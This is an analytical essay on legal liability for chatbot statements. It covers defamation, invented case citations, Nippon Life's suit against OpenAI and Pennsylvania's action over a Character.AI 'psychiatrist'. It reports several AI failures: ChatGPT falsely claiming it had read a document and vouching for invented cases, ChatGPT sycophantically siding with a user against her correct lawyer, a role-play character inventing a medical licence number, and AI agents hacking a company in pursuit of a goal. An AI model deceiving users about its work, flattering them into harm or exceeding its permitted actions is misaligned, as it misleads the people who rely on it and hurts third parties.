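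Both cases lacked evidence about how the company had built and tested its chatbot. Air Canada lost after saying nothing about its precautions, while OpenAI won when Walters could not show what precautions it had neglected. Outsiders will often have the same difficulty as Walters, because the developer has most of the relevant records. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, adds that judging OpenAI by industry practice favors OpenAI, which largely sets that practice, and might be harder on smaller companies.

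### Warnings and the reader's doubts

OpenAI's warnings were part of the evidence that it had taken reasonable care, according to passages from the ruling quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. They also helped OpenAI by affecting what Cason thought a reader could take the output to mean. OpenAI had put warnings in its terms of use, on its sign-up screen and below the box where Riehl typed. The last read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

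General warnings like these don't show users which answers to check. ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link was far more useful because it applied to Riehl's specific request, but ChatGPT then contradicted it by claiming to have read the document. Cason also noted that ChatGPT had told Riehl its knowledge ended well before the foundation sued. In the transcript, this message came after the accusation, so it could have helped Riehl reject the accusation but could not have affected how he first read it.

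Cason concluded that a reasonable user with Riehl's experience and these warnings would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". This is an odd basis for deciding that the output did not state facts, because people verify claims that they think might be true. Riehl testified that at one point he had suspected ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit against Walters, which it had found in files that were not public. OpenAI mentioned this in a footnote and argued that no reasonable user would have thought so. There is strong evidence that Riehl ended up disbelieving the accusation, but weaker evidence that it could never have looked like a statement of fact.

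A clinic at New York University's law school had warned the court about this before the ruling, in a brief that supported neither side. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) argued that a disclaimer is only one part of the context, which also includes how a company markets its product, and OpenAI had promoted GPT-4 for "greater accuracy". In an example they borrowed from the law professor Eugene Volokh, a newspaper that falsely calls a man a child molester can't escape a lawsuit by printing a front-page warning that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information. Walters's side similarly argued that "research tools are not works of fiction", as quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

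A commentary from the think tank AEI defends the ruling for encouraging AI companies to be open about their products' faults. Candour should not make a company easier to sue. But a standard warning costs a company almost nothing, and if it were enough to defeat every claim, the company would have less reason to reduce the errors. Goldman notes that lawsuits of this kind would then be pointless.

The ruling does not go that far, because so much of it depends on Riehl. Suppose a bank employee who had never heard of the foundation had asked about Walters, read the same paragraph and refused him a loan. The warnings would have been the same, but the reader would have believed the accusation and Walters would have suffered a loss because of it. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) thinks that as people come to trust chatbots more,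 courts may find it harder to say that reasonable users don't take chatbots' output as fact. Tedone expects that Walters would probably have struggled in England too, for a different reason. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader doesn't believe the statement.

Like *Moffatt*, *Walters v. OpenAI* is a poor guide to harder cases. A state trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and Walters would have lost on any one of the three grounds. The two decisions don't contradict each other, because Moffatt believed the chatbot, had no better information and paid for the mistake, while Riehl had the real document and lost only some time.

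### Who vouches for a machine's sentence

Rivers treated the chatbot's words as Air Canada's own, and Cason held that ChatGPT's words did not communicate facts to Riehl. Philosophers would say both rulings concern assertion, which commonly means vouching for what one says. An engineer who tells a town council that a bridge is safe vouches for that claim, but a student who reads the same sentence aloud to practise pronunciation does not.

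Philosophers disagree about what vouching involves. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists several theories on which assertion is governed by a rule, such as asserting only what is true, what one has good grounds for or what one knows. On other theories, asserting something means committing oneself to it. The book also raises the question of whether a machine can follow such a rule or commit itself to anything. A chatbot can produce true sentences, but it is harder to see how it could be committed to what it says, since it has nothing to lose if that turns out to be false.

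*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the objection that assertion requires intentions, which chatbots may not have. It accepts that their output could be called "quasi-assertion" but doubts that the lack of an intention changes how people learn from it. For example, if an airport employee asserts something by announcing a gate change over a loudspeaker, it is hard to see why a computer making the same announcement would not. Passengers learn the same thing either way. They also know whom to complain to if the gate is wrong, because they take both announcements to come from the airport or the airline.

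On one view, the deployer speaks through its chatbot. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) discusses this idea as "proxy-assertion". Companies often vouch for words they didn't choose, which weakens the objection that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words. For example, a shop that lets a sales assistant quote prices has authorised the quoting in general, and customers can reasonably treat a quoted price as the shop's. On this view, the deployer has to answer for a false reply as it would for a false sentence on a printed leaflet, though it may still escape liability if the law requires carelessness and it was careful.

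This view fits Moffatt's case well. The airline had set up the chatbot to answer questions about its own services, and nobody was in a better position to vouch for its refund policy. It could also have made the chatbot's answer true by paying the refund. The view is less convincing for ChatGPT, which people ask about all kinds of subjects. ChatGPT may give two users contradictory answers about the same claim, and OpenAI can hardly vouch for both. When ChatGPT falsely described Walters as an embezzler, OpenAI could not have made the description true.

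The opposite view is that nobody asserts anything. The chatbot can't vouch for a sentence, the company never considered it, and the user is reading text assembled by a machine. A customer then couldn't sue over a false statement, because nobody made one. But the company would still have some responsibility. A thermometer asserts nothing, yet its maker may still have to answer for a faulty one that leads a parent to ignore a fever. For defamation, Musser and colleagues similarly propose asking whether the developer passed up a reasonable design that would have reduced the risk, or failed to supervise the chatbot properly after release. They agree with OpenAI that releasing a chatbot that sometimes invents things should not count as negligence in itself.

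The drawback for the injured person is the burden of proof. Moffatt needed only a screenshot to show what Air Canada's chatbot had said. Proving that a different design would have prevented the error requires experts and access to the developer's records, and few people would go to that trouble over $650.88.

Williams and Bayne reject both proxy-assertion and the idea that talk of chatbots asserting things is a kind of fiction. They suggest "proto-assertion", a category they take from the way assertion develops in people. A proto-asserter does something like asserting without meeting all the conditions for it. This may describe chatbots better than saying that they fully assert things or don't assert at all, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for what they say. A small child who tells a visitor that the dog is friendly is perhaps a proto-asserter, but if the dog bites, the visitor would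 probably hold the parents responsible.

A company uses a disclaimer to avoid vouching for a statement, much as a friend does by saying "I think the shop shuts at six, but check". This can work for a single sentence, but it is less convincing when the company attaches the disclaimer to everything a product writes and also advertises the product as accurate. Air Canada would have had this problem if it had put "may be inaccurate" under its chatbot, because the chatbot was there to tell customers the airline's rules.

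### AI search summaries in Munich and Berlin

Within a week in 2026, two German courts disagreed on a similar question about AI-written search summaries. The Munich case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with its search results. Two related publishing companies in Munich said that in January 2026, searches for one of their trading names with the German word for "scam" produced summaries linking it to dubious business practices and subscription traps. They said Google's AI had confused them with unrelated firms.

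On 28 May the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The headnotes that editors added to LG München I (2026) say that Google is directly liable for the summaries as its own content, without the legal protection that search engines and hosts have for other people's material. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave three reasons: the summaries used their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and people they falsely accused would otherwise have had no legal remedy.

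Google argued, much as OpenAI had, that users should check the results themselves. The court rejected this, The Decoder reports in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The ruling differs from the one in Georgia, but less than it seems to, because the publishers wanted an order to stop the claims, not damages, and German law does not require proof of carelessness for such an order. Vetrugno points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that the falsehood was ordinary and that the case is interesting for its theory of liability.

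*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) summarises a similar theory defended by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They regard an AI as the agent of whoever deploys it, and note that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for any inaccuracies. One difference is that an editor can read a writer's work before publication, whereas OpenAI's expert in the Walters case said that a developer could not feasibly check each answer for accuracy as the model produced it. That is a reason to judge a company by how it tests its system and handles complaints, but it does little to help a business that the system has called a fraud.

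On 1 June, however, the Berlin Regional Court II declined to treat AI search summaries as the search engine's own commercial communication, because users understand that they summarise other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The Berlin claims were about trademarks and unfair competition, so the court did not have to decide who is responsible for a false accusation. The Munich ruling is an interim order, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

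The law firm Grünecker thinks the most important part of the Munich ruling may be the part about a company's duties after a complaint. Once someone reports a summary as unlawful, the company may have to check whether the sources support it, even when the violation is not obvious. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form. After they filled it in, Google asked for more information on 24 February. The summaries eventually changed, and one now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. Walters, by contrast, never asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued, and when he and Riehl entered the same questions the next day, neither could get ChatGPT to repeat the accusation.

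## Legal filings written with chatbots: lawyers, and a claimant without one

Frederick Riehl had the real complaint, so he soon found out that ChatGPT had invented its accusation against Mark Walters. A lawyer can often check a chatbot's list of past cases even faster, by looking up each one in a database. Many lawyers have filed such lists without checking, and judges have fined these lawyers, removed them from cases and reported them to their regulators.

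The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the case, his lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a reply. *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment about similar mistakes, summarises what happened next. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge, Kevin Castel, could find seven of the cases in the reply, and Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases instead of looking for them, and gave the court the results as excerpts. Castel called the legal analysis in them "gibberish".

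Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. According to Castel's opinion, ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the others were also in the major legal databases. Schwartz took this as confirmation, but it came from the program that had invented the cases. Amanda Guinzburg got a similar reassurance when she asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his firm and Peter LoDuca, the colleague who had signed the papers without checking the research. (The High Court's summary gives the penalty as $5,000 each.) Castel accepted lawyers' use of reliable AI tools, but objected to these lawyers submitting invented cases and then standing by them after the court had asked questions.

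### Why the person who signs has to check

The High Court's judgment covers two cases. In one, a trainee barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five non-existent decisions for a man who wanted temporary housing from the London Borough of Haringey. When the council's solicitor could not find them, Forey drafted a reply that referred to "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in search results. The court found that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that both would be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. Another judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre that hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

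In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million over a financing agreement. He and his solicitor gave the court 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. They attributed one invented decision to the judge dealing with the case. Al-Haroun had done the research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Al-Haroun apologised and tried to take all the blame. But the court found it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research, and reported the solicitor to his regulator.

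An American judge had reasoned in a similar way in 2024, according to a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who once worked for Donald Trump, gave his own lawyer three cases that Google's chatbot Bard had invented. Cohen had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine". The judge did not penalise him, partly because a client could expect a licensed lawyer to check the cases.

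The High Court says that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases, before relying on them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who use someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. One of the court's reasons was that free chatbots were "not capable of conducting reliable legal research". Models have improved a great deal since then, but the duty applies even if they are good at research, because lawyers are responsible for even an excellent trainee's work.

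Judges can't research every case that each side cites, so they rely on lawyers to cite real ones. A lawyer who signs a court paper clearly vouches for what it says, whereas philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can vouch for anything. The signature also deals with Bovens's problem of many hands, which is that it's hard to hold any one person responsible for something many people contributed to. A document may have passed through a client, a chatbot, a paralegal and a barrister, but the court can require the person who signed it to explain it, and that person could lose their licence.

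Lawyers can also look up the cases a chatbot cites in minutes or perhaps an hour, while a single fake one can damage the client's case and the lawyer's career. Suppose a chatbot invents only one citation in a hundred. If the errors are independent, a document with ten citations has almost a 10 per cent chance of including at least one invented case. With 45 citations, the chance is about 36 per cent.

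A tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the danger by telling a chatbot not to answer unless it was sure. The High Court doubted that this would help much. Schwartz's experience supports the court's doubt, since he asked directly about one case and got a false answer.

### How often it happens

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether invented cases were a problem. By November 2026 he had found 2,334 decisions, mostly ones in which a court had found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he said.

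The figures for lawyers support him. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June, about 40 per cent of them involving lawyers. That is roughly 420 cases involving lawyers in about three years, in a country with more than a million lawyers. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee's count of confirmed or suspected cases reached 100 in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

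But the database includes only errors that courts notice and write about, and a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot than one that doesn't exist. The High Court describes a tax appeal in which a man without a lawyer used AI to write his arguments. The cases he cited were genuine, but none of them helped him. If better models make this kind of mistake instead of inventing cases, Charlotin's count could fall faster than the number of errors. Lawyers would then have to read each decision, which takes much longer than confirming that it exists.

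Some recent penalties are much heavier than the one in *Mata*. A Canadian lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in Canada, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Some errors concern evidence rather than case law. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer who had used it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

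### Are lawyers a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while in Elish's examples the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In one example, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had only minutes to make sense of confusing readings. Much of the blame went to them, although they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude.

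Schwartz was in a much better position than those pilots. He had no control over what ChatGPT wrote, but he had weeks to check whether the cases existed, and nothing forced him to submit them. The same is true of Al-Haroun's solicitor. Both deserved blame for their own decisions, so Elish's term doesn't fit them well.

It comes closer to describing the law centre's paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain. She sent the email about "cosmetic errors", and the first judge to see it could not have known that she hadn't written it. Internal emails later showed that Forey had drafted it and that Hussain's supervisor had told her to send it with "I" changed to "we". Hussain had also repeatedly asked Forey for copies of the missing cases. The High Court found that she was "not at fault in any way". Without those records, she might have taken some of the blame that belonged to her seniors.

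Forey's position is less clear. She said nobody had supervised her or checked her written work during the second half of her training. Her chambers disputed this, and the court asked the regulator to look into it. She could still have checked the cases for free on the National Archives website. A junior lawyer would have a stronger excuse if their firm demanded so many AI-drafted documents that they had no time to check them. The High Court seems to have had this danger in mind when it told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

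Elish's idea also covers who escapes blame. The courts in these cases were judging lawyers, and had little reason to ask whether the developer had done enough to prevent invented citations. That question matters more when a company sells its tool for legal work. In *In re Dayal*, an Australian case in Charlotin's database, a lawyer submitted a list of authorities generated by an AI feature in his legal software, LEAP, without checking it. His regulator later barred him from running his own practice and put him under supervision for two years. He was at fault, but that doesn't show the software was good enough.

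Developers can also take an easy precaution, because a program can look up a case citation. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that does this, though he promotes it on his website and so has an interest in its success. A developer that lets its chatbot cite cases without a similar check leaves users to catch errors that a program could have caught.

### Graciela Dela Torre and her lawyer's letter

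People without lawyers may not know how to check a case. The High Court describes a tax appeal in which Mrs Harber presented nine invented decisions that she said came from a friend in a solicitor's office. When the tribunal questioned the decisions, she asked how it could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She had never heard of the public websites where anyone can read those cases.

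Graciela Dela Torre had a lawyer but dismissed him. She had disability insurance with the Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, Nippon Express USA. In 2019 the insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, but in November 2021 it decided that she was no longer disabled and stopped paying. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again.

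This account of what happened next comes mainly from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in an Illinois federal court in March 2026. A year after the settlement, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement). ChatGPT responded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a request to reopen the case.

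The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The claimant also filed 21 motions, one subpoena, and eight notices and statements in that case. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, in which she filed more than 50 further papers. Nippon Life attributes all these papers to ChatGPT, partly because of their style and the little symbols beside their headings. One of the papers cited a 2013 federal decision that the insurer says does not exist. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the decision, its reply included a claim to know the decision and a summary of it, much as it had for Schwartz.

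Dela Torre had asked about Probst's behaviour, not about the law. His letter may well have seemed dismissive to someone upset, but he was right about the release. Sycophancy is especially dangerous in a case like this, because agreeing with the user meant turning her against an adviser whose advice was correct. A better reply would have acknowledged that the letter was upsetting to read and explained that a release normally ends a dispute.

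### Nippon Life's three claims

Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. It also wants the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It makes three claims:

| Claim | What Nippon Life says OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Tortious interference with a contract | Knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it, without justification |
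| Abuse of process | Helped her use court procedures for an improper purpose, namely to harass the insurer |
| Unlicensed practice of law | Gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence |

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's argument that the chatbot isn't a person and doesn't have or use any "legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also called ChatGPT a research aid that "advances access to justice". It said Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

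Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are partly compatible, because a book of legal forms can help people even though it has no understanding of the law. But a book gives every reader the same text, while ChatGPT wrote arguments about Dela Torre's own settlement, which is much closer to what a lawyer does. ChatGPT has also passed a bar examination, as noted in the complaint, so it is hard to believe that it uses no legal skill.

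OpenAI doesn't gain much by denying that ChatGPT is a person. Nippon Life, which is suing the company, replied that OpenAI is responsible for its own tool. Rivers similarly treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website.

OpenAI has a stronger answer to the first claim, which requires it to have known about the contract and intended Dela Torre to break it. She told ChatGPT about the settlement, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI knew. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI learned of it by monitoring conversations, and that it trained ChatGPT to keep users engaged. Even if that is true, wanting to keep people chatting is very different from intending to break this contract. The order of events also helps OpenAI. By Nippon Life's own account, Dela Torre told Probst on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and began asking ChatGPT for legal help around 7 January.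 She already had the idea by then, though ChatGPT may have encouraged her and drafted the papers.

Nippon Life has also tried to show that AI systems can have intentions. It cited an OpenAI report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI replies that persistence does not amount to wanting an outcome. The agents' behavior during the hack is also weak evidence of what ChatGPT or OpenAI intended for Dela Torre's settlement.

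Abuse of process raises the same difficulty. The decisions Nippon Life cites extend liability to people who knowingly took part in the abuse or advised it. ChatGPT had Dela Torre's side of the story, and nothing in the complaint suggests that she told it she wanted to harass anyone.

The claim about unlicensed practice avoids most questions about intention. The statute bars any person without a licence from practising law, which Illinois courts have taken to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But Nippon Life sued under a statute written for individuals, instead of the more obvious choice, a 1917 Illinois law that prohibits corporations from providing legal services. The older statute it used also treats offenders as guilty of contempt of court, a penalty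 that does not by itself compensate anyone.

According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit users from getting tailored legal advice from ChatGPT. Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* notes that many of Dela Torre's filings came before the change. Such a term is weak protection if the chatbot still gives the advice when asked. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

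### Harm to someone who never took the advice

Nippon Life says it lost about $300,000 because Dela Torre acted on ChatGPT's advice. Unlike Moffatt, who lost money by believing Air Canada's chatbot, the insurer did not act on any chatbot's advice itself. Warnings and disclaimers offer little protection to people in its position. OpenAI can argue that Dela Torre agreed to its terms, but Nippon Life's complaint doesn't depend on any agreement with OpenAI. The insurer couldn't protect itself by being sceptical either, because a company that ignores even a weak motion risks losing it.

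The $300,000 that Nippon Life spent averages about $3,400 for each of the nearly 90 papers. Drafting a motion used to take time and skill, which limited how many one person could file. A chatbot can write one in minutes, but lawyers and judges still have to read it and respond. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns businesses to expect more frivolous or defective lawsuits.

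Dela Torre was both misled and at fault. When she first asked about Probst's letter, she had two advisers who disagreed and perhaps little idea which was right. She could have asked another lawyer, but she understandably preferred the answer that took her side. Her position changed in February 2025, when a judge told her that she could not reopen the case. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to distrust a bad assistant when they received feedback that clear, but Dela Torre went on filing papers for months.

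Nippon Life says that she acted out of anger and wanted revenge. That supports its claim that she abused the court process, but weakens the argument that she was relying on bad advice. Nippon Life replies, in effect, that she could not have filed so much without ChatGPT, because she had no legal training and said that she had injured hands. This argument is awkward for Nippon Life, which had stopped paying her because it thought she was no longer disabled. On its account, OpenAI contributed more to the volume of filings than to the mistaken belief behind them.

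The judge in her case was well placed to deal with her conduct. American courts can reject improper papers, fine the people who file them and require repeat offenders to ask permission before filing more. These powers protect the other side without requiring a court to decide what ChatGPT knew. But they may not recover the money the other side has already spent, since many people who represent themselves could not pay $300,000. OpenAI could, but its ability to pay is not a reason to make it do so.

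A better reason would be that OpenAI had neglected a sensible precaution, such as checking citations. It could also train ChatGPT to say plainly that a final settlement is very hard to undo, and to repeat this when a user comes back with a tenth motion in the same closed case. A claim based on carelessness or a defective product would focus on those precautions, while Nippon Life's three claims depend mostly on intention and licences.

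### Legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer

Kalish cites two studies in which software flagged more than 18 per cent of legal filings by people without lawyers as AI-written. This software makes mistakes, so the true share may be different, but it has risen each year since ChatGPT's release.

Many of these people have no better option. Without a chatbot, a tenant who has a week to answer an eviction claim and can't afford a lawyer may send no answer and lose the home by default. A chatbot can explain the deadline, find the right form and turn a confused account into a clear one, which is easier for a judge to deal with even if somebody has to check its citations. Cheap human help isn't always better. Charlotin's database includes the case of a Missouri man who hired an online consultant, supposedly a lawyer, to write his appeal cheaply. The consultant used AI, at least 22 of the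 citations were fake, and the court dismissed the appeal and ordered the man to pay $10,000.

A good lawyer also tells people when they have no case. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, told Law360 that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". Tripp thinks AI tends to treat everything as possible. If so, it may serve a tenant with a good defence well and still harm people who would be better off dropping their case. Dela Torre was one of those people, but she already had a lawyer who had given her the right answer, so her experience is a poor guide to what chatbots do for people who have no lawyer.

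If the court granted the order Nippon Life wants and treated ordinary legal answers as the practice of law, OpenAI could no longer give them, and tenants in Illinois would lose ChatGPT's help along with people who flood the courts. Licensing rules exist largely to protect clients. In a passage that Kalish quotes, the Illinois Supreme Court said in 1841 that they guard a person against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Nippon Life is the opponent of someone who used ChatGPT, not a client, and insurers have their own reasons to prefer opponents without legal help.

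The insurer's costs are still real. A narrower rule could let chatbots explain the law and draft papers as long as the developer checked the citations and tested whether the chatbot would tell users when they had no case. But the only question under the Illinois statute is whether someone practised law without a licence, so a judge has little basis for writing such a rule.

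## Pennsylvania's case against a chatbot that said it was a psychiatrist

Pennsylvania has sued over a chatbot that claimed to have a medical licence. That is easier to recognise than the unlicensed practice of law that Nippon Life alleges, which a court has to judge by comparing what ChatGPT did for Graciela Dela Torre with what a lawyer does.

The chatbot was on Character.AI, a website and app where people talk to characters created by users. On 1 May, the Pennsylvania Department of State filed its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) against Character Technologies, the company behind the site. According to the petition, users have made more than 18 million characters. A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

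The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him to see if medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with the UK's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and had worked in Philadelphia for a while, and it gave a licence number, PS306189, that is not valid for a doctor in the state.

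Steven Schwartz had a similar experience when he asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. A false answer was even more likely from Emilie, because the model was playing a psychiatrist and a psychiatrist would say yes. A user could look up the licence number, but people who feel too low to see a doctor may not think to.

By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. This figure doesn't show how many people were involved, or how many of them wanted help rather than a story.

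### What licensing law forbids

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars anyone but a medical doctor from practising medicine or purporting to practise it. It also bars anyone else from "holding forth" as authorised to practise, by using a title such as "physician" or in any other way. Lawyers usually call this "holding out", meaning presenting oneself to the public as qualified or licensed in a profession. If a court finds that someone has broken these rules, it must order them to stop.

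Pennsylvania does not have to show that anyone was injured, which makes its case much easier to prove than those of the other claimants so far. Jake Moffatt had to prove reliance and a loss, Mark Walters had to prove fault, and two of Nippon Life's three claims depend on what OpenAI knew or intended. Pennsylvania has to prove that the chatbot falsely claimed to have a licence and that the company is closely enough linked to that claim.

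Pennsylvania also doesn't need to prove that Emilie's advice was bad. In an interview quoted by Governor Josh Shapiro's administration, the speaker called the chatbot's information "really dangerous", but the complaint doesn't identify any medical error. Depression is a sensible thing to mention to someone with the investigator's symptoms.

There is good reason to forbid the false claim even when the advice is sound. Patients rely on a doctor's licence because they can rarely judge a diagnosis themselves. If false claims became common, patients would have more reason to doubt real doctors they met online.

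The law lets the medical board ask for an order to stop, but a patient harmed by following bad advice from Emilie would need a different kind of lawsuit to get compensation.

### Users' characters and the company's model

The act forbids certain conduct by a "person", and its drafters were thinking of human beings. It directs the court to stop an offender from practising "unless and until he has been duly licensed", and a chatbot can't be licensed. But Pennsylvania is suing the company, not Emilie, and "person" in the state's statutes generally includes corporations.

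Showing that Character Technologies held itself out as a doctor is harder, because the company never claimed to be a psychiatrist. The complaint accuses it of "allowing" a character to make that claim, and the law firm Dechert describes the character, Emilie, as user-created. The company might be practising medicine if its role resembles that of a clinic that puts a fake doctor in front of patients, but not if it resembles that of a landlord who unknowingly rents a room to one.

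The company is closer to the clinic because its own model generated the answers, including the licence number, even if a user wrote the description. The complaint quotes only Emilie's public description. Emilie's creator could also have given the model longer instructions about the character's career, which would strengthen the company's position.

The same issue could decide whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects the company. This federal law protects websites from liability for material that their users post, and a commentator quoted by TechTarget expects Character Technologies to rely on it. The law fits Emilie's description fairly well, if a user wrote it, but fits the conversation badly, since no user wrote "I actually am licensed in PA". The Munich court made a similar distinction about Google's AI summaries.

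A test of other companies' chatbots suggests that whether a chatbot claims to be licensed depends heavily on its design. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA presented lists of symptoms to chatbots on companion and role-play sites. Chatbots on five of the sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. Developers can evidently prevent most of these claims, although a few conversations by a reporter can't show how reliably.

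Some of the five chatbots took more prompting than others. Replika's first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the chatbot it was a doctor, so the reporter could hardly have been deceived. On Talkie, by contrast, "Dr. Jenna" was already available to anyone and had more than 1,300 followers. Emilie was also a ready-made character, so users didn't have to invent its profession.

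### Whether a fictional doctor holds itself out

Character Technologies says that its characters are fictional and meant for role-play, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. In Dechert's summary, the company argues that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would be strong against a claim like Moffatt's, but it matters much less here because Pennsylvania doesn't have to show that anyone relied on Emilie.

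The company could put the point better by arguing that saying "I'm a doctor" in fiction doesn't count as holding oneself out as one. An actor who says it in a hospital drama makes no claim to a licence, because the audience knows that the line belongs to the character. In the Walters case, Judge Cason similarly considered OpenAI's warnings when deciding how a reader could understand ChatGPT's words. An imaginary psychiatrist also has good uses, since it could help a novelist test a scene or a nervous patient rehearse an appointment.

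But unlike viewers of a hospital drama, Emilie's users can describe their own symptoms to the character and get replies that may be about their real lives. A user who then asks whether the doctor is licensed where they live may no longer be treating the conversation as fiction, if they ever were. The disclaimer indicates that the licence is imaginary, but the character says it is real.

A warning given when a user asks about a real licence would work better than a notice on every chat. The chatbot could briefly leave its role and explain that it is a program and has no licence. A novelist would lose very little, and a worried user would be corrected when they needed it. The company would still have to recognise such questions across millions of characters, and a simple filter for the word "doctor" would flag Dr Watson as well as Emilie.

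Pennsylvania asked the court to order the company to stop "engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery". That wording could be read narrowly or broadly. An order against claiming a real licence or giving a licence number would be easier to follow and would still allow most fiction. If the court held that Emilie practised medicine by discussing depression, the same reasoning might apply to any chatbot that responds to a list of symptoms. The complaint relies more on the title and the false licence number, so the court could rule for the state without holding that discussing depression is practising medicine.

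### Garcia and the free-speech defence

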